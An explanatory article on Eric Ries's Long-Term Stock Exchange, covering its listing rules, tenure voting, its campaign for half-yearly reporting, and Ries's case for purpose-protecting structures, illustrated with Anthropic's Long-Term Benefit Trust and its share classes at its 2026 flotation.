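# The Long-Term Stock Exchange: Eric Ries's listing rules and their application to AI companies

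## What is the Long-Term Stock Exchange, and who has joined it?

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is a US stock exchange for companies that want to plan in years and decades rather than quarters. Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who wrote *The Lean Startup* (2011), founded it. Companies that list there must publish policies on their stakeholders (such as employees, customers, communities and shareholders), long-term strategy, pay, board oversight and dealings with long-term investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the exchange in May 2019, and trading began in September 2020. Three companies are listed on it today, and all three are also listed on a larger exchange. Ries has since applied the same ideas to AI companies, especially Anthropic, in a 2026 book. LTSE has also filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock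 Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

### How exchanges and their rules work

A stock exchange runs a market, in which computers match orders to buy shares with orders to sell them. It also lists companies, which means that it admits their shares under certain conditions, called listing standards, and holds the companies to those standards afterwards. On most exchanges the standards cover matters such as a company's size, its number of shareholders and the independence of its directors. A company that breaks them can lose its listing.

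In the United States, a share can trade on any national exchange, no matter which exchange lists the company (Harty, 2021, *Silicon Valley’s Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies*). So an exchange with hardly any listed companies can still handle trades in thousands of stocks. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq dominate the listings business.

US law treats an exchange as a "self-regulatory organization". The exchange writes rules for its members (the brokerage firms that trade on it) and its listed companies, and must enforce them itself under SEC supervision, so that the people closest to the market do the daily policing. It must file each rule change with the SEC, which publishes the text and invites comments. Most major changes need the SEC's approval. Minor ones can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. LTSE used this quicker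 route in April 2026 for a fee discount to attract new members (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026).

Another filing from the same month, in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2026), gave listed companies five years, up from four, of certain free services from an LTSE affiliate, such as help with investor relations. LTSE told the SEC that the change would help it compete for listings. An exchange regulates the same companies it is trying to attract, so as a safeguard, only LTSE's separate regulatory staff can decide whether a company's policies meet the exchange's rules, according to LTSE's *About Bladex*.

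In a dual listing, a company lists the same shares on two exchanges, usually with one as its primary listing, and must meet the standards of both. If it leaves the second exchange, its shares keep trading on the first.

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company above all for its shareholders' financial benefit. It rests partly on legal doctrine and partly on shareholders' power to elect the board or sell to a buyer who will replace it. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose, and the people the company affects, alongside shareholders' returns. A company takes on that status in its charter, under state law. An LTSE listing adds conditions that last as long as the listing does, and a company can list there without being a public benefit corporation, or be one without listing there.

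### The case against short-termism

Ries blames incentives more than bad managers for short-termism, the habit of giving up long-term value to meet near-term targets. Public companies report results every three months, and a company that misses analysts' forecasts may see its share price drop. Executives often hold much of their pay in shares. When a quarter looks weak, the easiest fix is to cut something whose benefits are years away. LTSE's *Championing a Brighter Future for Business* adds that the pressure for quick gains keeps companies from serving anyone except their shareholders.

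On this view, good intentions won't last unless the rules change too. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, declared that companies should serve all their stakeholders. According to Harvard Law School research cited by Harty, the statement was "mostly for show". Ries told Harty that the pandemic had been a severe test of which companies meant such promises, and he sees a listing standard as a way to hold companies to them. Business leaders outside Silicon Valley also worry about short-termism. In 2018 Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Warren Buffett of Berkshire Hathaway wrote that short-term markets had discouraged companies with a longer view from going public.

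One of the two figures LTSE has cited as evidence is the average time investors hold a share, which fell from about eight years in 1960 to about eight months in 2015. The drop is real, but the average is a poor guide to what most owners do. The usual method divides the number of shares in existence by the number that change hands in a year, so a few very fast traders can lower the average. Suppose that 90 of a company's 100 shares stay with the same owners all year, while day traders sell each of the other 10 shares 15 times. That makes 150 sales and an average holding period of 100/150 of a year, or eight months.

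The other figure, from a 2005 paper by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, is harder to dismiss. They surveyed about 400 US financial executives, and 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, to meet an earnings target. The answer carries some weight because it makes the executives themselves look bad. Still, it doesn't show how much they cut in practice, or whether the lost spending would have paid off.

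Mark Roe, a Harvard Law School professor and the best-known doubter, accepts that some executives behave this way but denies that it does much damage to the economy as a whole. Research spending by US business has risen as trading sped up, whereas it should have fallen if impatient shareholders were depriving companies of long-term investment. Roe finds that large companies have borrowed enough to replace much of what they paid out in share buybacks, which critics often blame for draining companies of cash. Investors have also placed very high values on technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. Roe argues that big mutual funds and pension funds keep their shares about as long as they used to.

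That is a strong but incomplete reply to the claim in LTSE's working paper *Building for Generations* that public markets "consistently reward short-term signals and discount long-term decisions". Research spending could have risen and still be lower than it would have been under more patient owners. And some of the technology companies that investors prize, including Google's parent and Meta, have founders with enough votes to overrule other shareholders, which is roughly the kind of protection Ries wants more companies to have.

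The survey measures pressure inside individual companies, while Roe's figures measure the total across companies. Both could be right if cuts at one company are small or if another company picks up the dropped project. The survey is probably enough to justify a voluntary exchange, since it only has to show that some companies would benefit from protection from that pressure. Changing the law for every public company would require a better answer to Roe.

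### From a book to an exchange

Ries proposed the exchange at the end of *The Lean Startup*. According to Harty, the plan would tie executive pay to long-term performance, curb speculative trading, and give managers enough power to pursue long-term ideas. CFO Brew's *The stock exchange that asked the SEC for quarterly reporting changes* (2026) dates LTSE's founding to 2016. Early on, it raised about $19 million from around 70 investors, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Greylock Partners.

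In 2018 LTSE worked with IEX, an existing exchange, on listing standards for companies on that exchange, while preparing to apply for its own licence. The SEC approved LTSE in May 2019 as the country's 14th national securities exchange. The following month LTSE filed Rule 14.425, which requires its listed companies to publish their long-term policies (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2019). The pandemic delayed the exchange's opening until September 2020. In June 2022 James Walton, a grandson of Walmart's founder, invested $100 million in LTSE.

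The exchange had money, a licence and a working market, but it opened with no listed companies. The first ones joined almost a year later.

### The companies

On 26 August 2021, Asana, which makes software for managing work, and Twilio, which makes software that businesses use to communicate with their customers, began dual listings on LTSE while staying on the NYSE. Ries told Harty that dual listings were a way to build confidence, and that LTSE would start with existing public companies, then dual-list companies going public for the first time, and only then pursue primary listings. Jim Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Harty that a new and unproven exchange that hoped to live off listings "is going to starve."

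Twilio left after 16 months. In December 2022 Twilio (2022) announced that it would give up its LTSE listing at the end of the month and keep its NYSE listing. It had committed itself to an operating profit from 2023 (on a measure that leaves out some accounting costs), had reviewed its discretionary expenses, and had decided that the cost of a second listing was "no longer justified". This is close to the behaviour in the survey of finance chiefs, since Twilio faced a profit target for the coming year and cut its membership of an exchange for long-term companies as discretionary spending. It doesn't follow that Twilio gave up on the long term, because a company may sensibly decide that a listing isn't worth the money. But leaving was easy, and shareholders could trade Twilio's shares the next day as before.

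ThredUp, an online seller of second-hand clothes, joined in 2023. The third current member is Bladex, a trade-finance bank in Panama that the central banks of Latin America and the Caribbean set up. LTSE shows Asana, Bladex and ThredUp as its listed companies, as did CFO Brew in March 2026, which noted that each is also listed on a major exchange. Bladex says it has been on the NYSE since 1992, and Fidelity's *BLX* gives the NYSE as its primary exchange. No company has made LTSE its only or primary listing, and the exchange is still on the first of the steps Ries described to Harty five years ago.

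The three companies listed on LTSE are a small share even of those it considers suitable. An internal analysis in January 2024 found that fewer than 15% of the more than 4,000 US public companies showed the commitment to long-term value that a dual listing requires. If the number of suitable companies is close to 600 (15% of 4,000), about one in 200 is listed.

LTSE's main example of how members benefit is ThredUp. LTSE says the "long-term investor quality" of ThredUp's shareholders is 132% greater than that of similar companies' shareholders. But LTSE designed the score and calculates it partly from its own data, and one company's results aren't enough to tell whether the listing attracted patient investors or whether they were there already. Marketing is a more concrete benefit. LTSE says its joint advertising campaign with ThredUp reached 1.5 million new consumers.

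LTSE also handles little trading. On its first day in September 2020, it handled 283,765 shares, worth $117.7 million. On the day before the first listings, by Harty's count, it handled about 3,500 shares, while Nasdaq's largest exchange handled more than a billion trades. In its April 2026 fee filing, LTSE told the SEC that its share of US stock trading was "less than 1%". That trading is split among 17 exchanges and 31 alternative trading systems, and no exchange has more than 15%, but LTSE still ranks near the bottom.

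LTSE's business always included more than listing and trading fees. Harty reports that in 2021 it thought of itself more as a software company. It sold tools for planning recruitment and tracking who owns a start-up's shares, and said that one in five venture-backed companies used its software.

### The campaign for half-yearly reports

LTSE may end up having more influence on companies that never join it than on those that do. In September 2025 it announced that it would ask the SEC to reconsider mandatory quarterly reporting. LTSE's announcement recounted that the SEC had required public companies to report twice a year from 1955 and quarterly from 1970. LTSE filed its *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Quarterly Reporting Requirements* (2025) on 30 September. Under the proposal, any US public company could choose to report every six months, whatever its exchange. LTSE (2025) argued that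 compulsory quarterly reports had increased short-term pressure and volatility and had led companies to invest too little in innovation.

Bill Harts, the exchange's chief executive, also told an audience of finance chiefs in March 2026 that reporting is "extremely onerous" and takes attention away from the business, and that smaller companies avoid going public partly because of the burden. If fewer reports save money and do investors little harm, they are worthwhile even if Roe is right about short-termism.

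SEC leaders had already backed the change by the day LTSE formally requested it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Receives Petition to Scrap Quarterly Financial Reporting* (2025). Harts instead recalls that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, endorsed the idea soon after LTSE filed, and says the exchange had held no private talks with Atkins beforehand. President Trump had also called for the change, both that autumn and in his first term, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026) points out.

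On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed rules whose main features match what LTSE had asked for. They would let a company replace its three quarterly reports a year, on Form 10-Q, with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. Quarterly reporting would remain the default, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). The new form would require the same information as Form 10-Q, but for six months instead of three. Companies would have 40 or 45 days after the half-year to file it, depending on their status, and the public had 60 days to comment on the proposal, according to PLI's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

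Investors' groups opposed the SEC's retreat from quarterly reporting. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported objections from the CFA Institute and the CFP Board, which certify investment analysts and financial planners, and from the Investment Adviser Association. They warned of wider gaps in what investors know and higher costs for advisers and their clients. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (Keep It Quarterly, 2026), a campaign page, puts the number of public comments above 200,000 and cites an independent tracker at Ohio State that found 99% of them opposed. But people who write to a regulator are self-selected, and the campaign urges its readers to write in, so the comments are weak evidence of what investors in general think.

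The academic criticism may matter more. A group of Wharton School professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reports and understated the harms. The rule was still a proposal when their article appeared on 24 November 2026, more than a year after LTSE's petition.

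## What must a listed company do?

Rule 14.425, the LTSE rule in force today, requires every listed company to publish five long-term policies, but lets the company decide how to pay its executives and how its shareholders vote. An earlier set of rules, which LTSE designed in 2018 for companies listing on IEX, would have set requirements for both. No company ever listed under the 2018 rules, and LTSE gave up those requirements between 2018 and 2019.

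### The 2018 rules on pay and disclosure

The 2018 rules would have created an optional category called "LTSE Listings on IEX". According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2018), only companies going public could join it, either on IEX alone or on IEX and another exchange at once. Asana and Twilio wouldn't have qualified because they were already listed on the NYSE when they joined LTSE.

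Companies pay executives partly in shares that vest, meaning the executive earns them in stages by staying at the company. IEX's *Text of Proposed Rule Change* (2018) required these awards to vest over at least five years, and awards that vested with time couldn't start vesting in the first year. Companies also couldn't tie incentive pay to results over less than a year, which ruled out quarterly bonuses but still allowed annual ones. Vesting could speed up only if the executive died or became permanently unable to work. The board's pay committee also had to set vesting and holding periods for executives who retired or resigned, which would have made it harder for a chief executive to cut research to lift the share price, then leave and sell their shares.

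The pay committee could shorten these periods for "business necessity" if the company publicly explained the reason. Awards on a shorter schedule couldn't exceed 5% of the shares the company had authorised for grants that year. Pay agreements at least a year old when the company listed were exempt if the company disclosed them.

At least 40% of directors' pay had to be in stock tied to long periods. The company decided what counted as long and only had to publish its decision.

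The board also needed a committee for long-term strategy, with at least three directors, most of them independent. Each year the committee had to approve a public account of the company's strategy, including its definition of "long-term", the measures managers used to predict success, and their milestones and progress towards them. The committee could withhold details that would seriously help competitors, but the company had to say that it was withholding something and publish it once it was no longer sensitive, even if the strategy had changed by then.

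Three further disclosures covered areas where short-termism might show up in the accounts. A company had to report how much it spent on training, in total and per employee, and how it divided its research spending between short-term and long-term work. It also had to publish its earnings per share as if it hadn't bought back any shares in the past year. If a company earns $100 million and buys back 20 million of its 100 million shares, its total earnings don't change, but its earnings per share rise from $1.00 to $1.25 on the new share count, while the adjusted figure stays at $1.00.

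The rule on earnings guidance barred a company from forecasting its revenue, income or earnings per share more than once a year. The company could update a forecast if the law required it or if the forecast had become misleading. Quarterly reports would have continued, so this was a narrower change than the half-yearly reporting that LTSE later campaigned for. Managers would no longer have set public quarterly targets, though Wall Street analysts could still have done so.

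### Tenure voting

Under tenure voting, the most unusual part of the 2018 rules, a share gains votes the longer the same owner holds it. All shares of a listed class had to start with the same number of votes on the day of listing. If that number is one, then:

votes per share = min(10, 1 + m/12)

Here m is the number of full months the owner has been on the company's register since the listing. A share gains one vote a year and reaches the limit of ten votes after nine years. A company could choose a faster rate, but not a higher limit.

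An investor who has held 1 million registered shares for five years (m = 60) has six votes per share, or 6 million votes. If the other 5 million shares are new and have one vote each, their owners have 5 million votes in total. The investor can therefore outvote all the other owners together while owning a sixth of the shares.

To gain votes, an owner had to be the holder of record as well as keep the shares for the holding period. People who buy shares through a broker usually hold them in "street name", which means the company's books list a nominee instead of the owner. These shares would have stayed at one vote each, however long they were held. An owner could become the holder of record with a paper certificate or through a direct registration programme, an electronic system for putting shares in the owner's own name. A fund that kept its shares with a bank could also qualify if the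 register named both the fund and the bank.

Shares lost their extra votes when they passed to a new owner, and even when an owner moved them back to a broker without selling. A company could make exceptions for formal changes in registration, such as an owner adding a spouse's name to the shares. It could also let its board cancel extra votes if someone had secretly sold shares while staying on the register, provided the owner could challenge the decision.

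All this complicated a common safeguard, because nobody could know how many votes new shares would end up with. IEX's ordinary rules required companies to get shareholders' approval for certain deals in which the new shares would carry at least 20% of the existing votes. IEX proposed to assume that each new share would gain as many votes as the existing shares had on average. If a company has S shares carrying V votes, then N new shares count as N × V/S votes, which is N/S of the existing votes. For a company with one class of shares, the test is therefore whether the new shares equal at least 20% of the old ones.

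In the first five years after listing, each new share counted as at least two votes. A newly listed company whose shareholders had no extra votes yet would therefore have needed approval to issue 10% in new shares. The SEC (2018) accepted the formula but noted the lack of data on how shares with such votes behave.

### Would tenure voting entrench founders?

Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company when it lists, registers the shares and never sells. If nobody else registers, the founder has a majority of the votes after just over three years, and 71% after nine. If all the other shareholders also register on the first day and never sell, the founder keeps 20% of the votes. Most real companies would fall between these two cases, with the effect of tenure voting depending on how many outside investors register and how long they hold their shares.

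The Council of Institutional Investors (2019), an association of pension funds and other large investors, expected few such investors to register. In its experience, many asset managers are very reluctant to register, while company insiders are sure to. The need to opt in would also leave out many small and foreign shareholders. According to the SEC's summary, IEX defended the rule by saying that all common shareholders would have the same chance to gain votes, whereas founders of a dual-class company own a separate class with more votes. The rule as written does give shareholders that equal chance, but this doesn't answer the Council's point, because the right to register is worth less to investors who find it hard to use.

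A founder who passed 50% of the votes would also have been exempt from some of the other 2018 rules. IEX exempted companies with a controlling shareholder from the rule that independent directors choose board candidates, but not from the limits on executive pay. A company could also combine tenure voting with a separate class of unlisted shares that had more votes from the start.

The Council's best argument is that tenure voting rewards investors for how long they have held their shares rather than how long they plan to keep them. An investor who has held shares for nine years and plans to sell next month has ten votes a share, while one who bought yesterday and plans to stay for twenty years has one. Past patience may help predict future patience, but the rule provided no way to check. The Council also pointed to France, where it said tenure voting had increased the influence of a government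 that cared less about long-term value.

The Council's other main complaint was that the 2018 rules had no end date. A few US companies had adopted tenure voting in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and at least one found it hard to get rid of even after its leaders decided it was harmful. The Council wanted extra votes to lapse after seven years at most, unless shareholders renewed them in a ballot with one vote per share. It cited research showing that dual-class companies have an early advantage in market value that disappears six to nine years after they go public. At the minimum rate, tenure voting would have given founders their greatest power at about that point. Tenure voting differs enough from dual-class stock that the research doesn't settle whether it needs an end date, but it does make a permanent system harder to defend.

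The Council conceded that tenure voting was better than ordinary dual-class shares, and much better than the structure at Snap, the social media company, which sold non-voting shares to the public. But it didn't accept that these were the only alternatives. Of 140 US companies that went public on US exchanges in 2018, only 15 had more than one class of votes. Tenure voting would probably have been an improvement at a company whose founder would otherwise have insisted on dual-class shares, but worse at one that would otherwise have given every share one vote.

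### Approval, review and withdrawal

All 23 letters that the SEC received about the proposed 2018 rules supported them. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen were among those who thought the rules could encourage more companies to go public and plan for the long term. Andreessen also expected them to give investors more information and link executives' pay to long-term results. Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, favoured giving long-standing investors a greater say and welcomed the extra disclosures.

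Some supporters had money at stake. Founders Fund (2018) told the SEC that it had invested in LTSE, as did Ohanian and Tan (2018) of Initialized Capital. That makes the unanimity less impressive, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. Techstars (2018), which invests in start-ups, came closer to offering evidence from companies when it reported that most of its portfolio companies saw quarterly earnings as a constraint on public companies.

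Only two letters contained reservations, and these were mild. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, objected to unequal votes in general but acknowledged that some investors might prefer tenure voting to the alternatives. The investment firm Inherent Group usually preferred a single class of shares, but supported giving long-term shareholders more influence if managers stayed accountable and small shareholders were treated fairly.

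On 27 June 2018, IEX added a requirement that companies explain the voting system on their websites in plain English. SEC staff approved the rules two days later. They reasoned that any shareholder could earn the extra votes, and that nobody would lose existing votes because a company would have the system in place before it sold shares to the public.

On 29 June, the day of the approval, the SEC told IEX that the approval was on hold and that the agency's commissioners would review the decision, which staff had made on their behalf (SEC, *Order Setting Aside the Order by Delegated Authority Approving SR-IEX-2018-06*, 2020). In July, the SEC's *Order Scheduling Filing of Statements on Review* (2018) invited further statements by 20 August but gave no reason for the review. IEX withdrew the proposal on 15 August. Its spokeswoman said that IEX had consulted LTSE and still supported LTSE's mission,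 while Ries said that LTSE had always planned to build its own exchange (McCrank, *IEX drops proposal for startup LTSE to run listings on its exchange*, 2018). The SEC formally cancelled the staff approval in November 2020.

LTSE applied for its own licence in November 2018 and left tenure voting out. A spokesman said at the time that LTSE would add it "relatively soon", according to a press report that the Council of Institutional Investors quoted. The voting rules in the application were much like those of the NYSE and Nasdaq, which let a company go public with several classes of shares. Tenure voting was the most disputed feature of the 2018 rules, but the commissioners never said it was the reason those rules failed.

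### Rule 14.425

The rule that LTSE proposed in June 2019 took a different approach. Where the 2018 rules had told companies what to do about pay and votes, Rule 14.425 tells them to explain what they do. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) sets out the minimum contents of each policy:

| Policy | What the company must explain | Nearest part of the 2018 rules |
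|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Which groups are critical to its long-term success; its impact on the environment and its community; its approach to diversity and inclusion, to investing in employees, and to rewarding employees and other stakeholders | Policies on the environment, community and diversity; figures for training |
| Strategy | What it means by "long-term"; how that horizon relates to its plans and measures of success; how it puts long-term priorities into practice throughout the organisation | A published strategy with milestones and progress |
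| Pay | How the pay of executives and directors fits its long-term success and its measures of that success | Five-year vesting; no incentives measured over less than a year; 40% of directors' pay in stock |
| Board | How the board takes part in the company's long-term focus, and whether the board or any committee oversees long-term strategy | A dedicated strategy committee |
| Investors | How it engages with long-term investors | Up to ten votes a share for long-standing registered owners |

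The company must review the policies at least once a year, post them free on its website and tell shareholders where to find them. It can write them as it likes, provided they fit five principles. Under these principles, long-term companies should consider a broad group of stakeholders, measure success in years and decades, match pay to long-term performance, have boards that oversee long-term strategy, and engage with their long-term shareholders.

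The principles put some limits on what a company can write. For example, defining "long-term" as the next two quarters would contradict the principle about years and decades. But the rule doesn't prescribe a vesting period or voting system, and it doesn't cover buybacks or earnings forecasts. It also sets no minimum horizon, so a company with a three-year horizon could probably comply as easily as one with a thirty-year horizon.

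The SEC received only one letter about Rule 14.425, from the Council of Institutional Investors. The Council, LTSE's main critic, had opposed the exchange's licence application about six months earlier, but it supported the rule and called the policies "thoughtful, well-structured". This version of LTSE's idea was easier to agree on because it leaves the hard choices to each company.

### How LTSE enforces the policies

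LTSE told the SEC that it would review each company's policies once a year, and whenever else it had reason to, to check that they covered every required element, were consistent with the principles, and were public. LTSE's *Listing Standards* page still lists the same five principles and policies, but the SEC has approved a change to how LTSE enforces them.

Originally, LTSE staff who found a fault in a company's policies could only reprimand the company publicly or move to delist it. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change to Amend LTSE Rule 14.501* (2021) gave companies a chance to fix the problem first. A company now has 45 days to submit a plan, and LTSE can give it up to 180 days to comply. The company must announce the fault publicly within four business days of being notified, and LTSE can still reprimand or delist the company. The change came five months before the first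 companies listed, so none of them were subject to the original rule.

A company can correct a failure to comply by changing its conduct, rewriting the policy, or both, as long as the result fits the principles. This makes the policies a weak commitment. If a company says that it judges executives on five-year results and then starts judging them on one-year results, it may be able to comply by rewriting the policy.

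The rule may add little to what investors already know about a company's pay policy. LTSE acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* that companies already disclose much of this information under the SEC's ordinary rules. It argued that long-term investors would still benefit from having the relevant parts in one place, perhaps with more detail.

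A software company might give its executives shares that vest over four years, pay them a bonus based on annual revenue, and pay its directors 70% in cash and 30% in stock. Under the 2018 rules, it would have had to lengthen the vesting period and give its directors more stock, but could have kept the bonus. Under Rule 14.425, it could keep the whole plan, but would have to explain that the shares give executives a stake in the company's future, that revenue growth is one of its long-term measures, and that directors own stock too. LTSE might question the explanation, but the plan wouldn't break any numerical limit.

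The stakeholder policy probably adds more. The same company would have to name the groups it considers critical, discuss its impact on its community, and say how it invests in its employees and rewards them for its long-term success. If its list of critical groups left out the towns around its data centres, people there could see the omission and ask about it. The company wouldn't have to spend any particular amount on training, share profits with its staff or give any of these groups a vote. If it later closed its training programme to meet a quarterly target, LTSE could ask whether the policy was still accurate, and the company could respond by reopening the programme or by describing a different approach to its employees.

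## What does Ries say AI companies should do?

In *Incorruptible*, published in May 2026, Ries recommends that founders write their company's purpose into its legal structure while they still control it, and give real power to people who can't profit from abandoning that purpose. These protections are harder to undo than the long-term policies of a company listed on LTSE, which the company can rewrite when they become inconvenient. His main example among AI companies is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where a trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its co-founders kept a majority of the votes on most other matters.

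### The argument of *Incorruptible*

Ries calls the pressure that pulls successful companies away from their founding purpose "financial gravity." It comes from investors, boards and would-be buyers, and it grows with success because a valuable company is a more attractive takeover target. "Their very success becomes a liability," he says in ImpactAlpha's *From lean startups to spiritual holding companies*, an interview about the book. He has watched founders lose control of their companies, and boards or private equity firms betray what the founders built.

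Most founders think their own values will protect the company. In *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, an excerpt from the book, Ries (2026) describes a call with a scientist he refers to as The Professor, whose lab had built an AI that could design new medicines but also poisons and bioweapons. The researchers The Professor wanted to hire asked what would happen if investors demanded quick profits, or replaced him with someone who didn't care about misuse. He answered that he would be chief executive and knew his own values. Ries took the call outside an event honouring another founder, who had lost his job despite making billions for his investors.

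Ries argues that good intentions fail because a company can replace the person who holds them. Shareholders elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Founders who sell shares to raise money usually sell votes too, so their control shrinks as the company grows. Ries therefore urges them to act early, telling The Professor, "You're about to lock yourself into exactly the future you fear."

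These stories show how a company can lose its purpose, but not how often it happens. They also come from the founders' side. Boards sometimes remove a chief executive who is wasting money or mistreating staff, and a structure that protects a good founder from investors may protect a bad one too.

Ries says companies should combine a shared purpose, which he calls an "ethos", with a structure that enforces it. He thinks the true purpose of companies is human flourishing rather than maximum profit, and that a company should write its purpose into its operating rules. A purpose without legal force lasts only as long as the people in charge believe in it, but legal force is little use if the staff don't share the purpose. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as CEO within days after most of the staff threatened to quit.

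### Ways to lock in a purpose

Becoming a public benefit corporation is the mildest of the legal protections available to founders. It lets directors refuse a profitable deal. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, because he had offered so much more than their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

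But they could also have sold. The law lets directors decide how to balance profit against purpose, and shareholders still elect those directors. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over that balance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Ries's stronger remedies, which he groups under the name "spiritual holding company", change who holds the votes. At the clothing company Patagonia, a purpose trust holds all the voting shares. The trustees of a purpose trust must use its property to serve a stated aim, rather than look after it for particular people as ordinary trustees do. No one can buy control of Patagonia unless the trustees agree to sell.

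A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes, so the company can sell shares to the public without exposing itself to a takeover. Ries also cites the British retailer John Lewis, which a trust owns on behalf of its employees, and REI, an American outdoor-equipment retailer that belongs to its customers.

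Purpose trusts and controlling foundations separate the right to a company's profits from the right to run it. Neela Hummel, a financial planner, praised Anthropic for separating "economics and stewardship", according to *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (2026), part of How Is Incorruptible Going?, a website about the book's progress. Trustees with no financial stake can't be tempted by a high share price, but they also lose no money if they do the job badly. Shareholders who elect poor directors do lose money, which gives them a reason to pay attention.

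### Do such companies last longer?

Ries told ImpactAlpha that companies with these structures are "much more likely to live to year 50" than conventional ones. ImpactAlpha's account of the interview doesn't quantify the difference or cite a study, so the claim needs more support.

Selection could explain much of any such difference, because founders often adopt these structures after a company has succeeded. Patagonia was 49 years old when its owners transferred it in 2022, and John Lewis was 65 when it became a partnership in 1929. They survived those decades under ordinary ownership, so their age isn't evidence that the structure helps companies reach 50. REI is a better example for Ries because it has been a cooperative since it began in 1938.

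The distortion can be large. Suppose 5% of all companies reach age 50, but 30% of those that reach age 30 do. If founders transfer companies to foundations only when the companies are 30 years old, then 30% of foundation-owned companies will reach 50, compared with about 5% of the rest. Foundation-owned companies will look about six times as likely to survive, even if foundation ownership makes no difference.

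A fair comparison would start on the day of the transfer and match each company with a conventional one of the same age, size, industry and profitability. It would also have to account for takeovers, because many studies count an acquired company as not surviving, and a controlling foundation can refuse to sell. The structure does prevent takeovers in this way, but that doesn't mean the business is healthier. Survival also doesn't show that a company has kept its purpose, which is what Ries wants to protect.

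### Anthropic's trust

Ries calls for new institutions to govern powerful technologies, and he presents Anthropic as a company that has both parts of his remedy. "They have the ethos, the strong internal alignment around a principle," he told ImpactAlpha, and "they have this structure." He isn't a neutral judge, since by his own account he played a small role in designing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he co-founded Answer.AI, an AI research lab.

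ImpactAlpha illustrates Anthropic's principles with the company's refusal to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal angered the Trump administration, which blacklisted the company. Ries said he had never seen a private company under so much pressure. The refusal is good evidence of Anthropic's ethos but weaker evidence that its trust is effective, since the founders were running the company and might have refused without it.

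Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It took two years to set up, and its power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that these shares let trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Trustees now elect and can remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

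According to Anthropic's prospectus, its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had chosen, and the new majority could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. This takes time, so it works only if the trustees learn of the danger early enough. Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

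The trust also lacked its board majority in early October 2026 because one of its four seats was empty, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees had given up the majority that was their main source of power.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reports similar doubts from Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped pick the first ones. He also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

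In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, although they can choose directors who know more about AI than they do.

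### Who controls Anthropic after the flotation?

Anthropic, Ries's leading example, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold shares at $83 each and named no other exchange, including LTSE, which Ries founded. Its unequal voting rights needn't have prevented an LTSE listing, because LTSE's rules allow several classes of shares.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the flotation, sets out five classes:

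| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
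| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders would win even if every public shareholder voted against them. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

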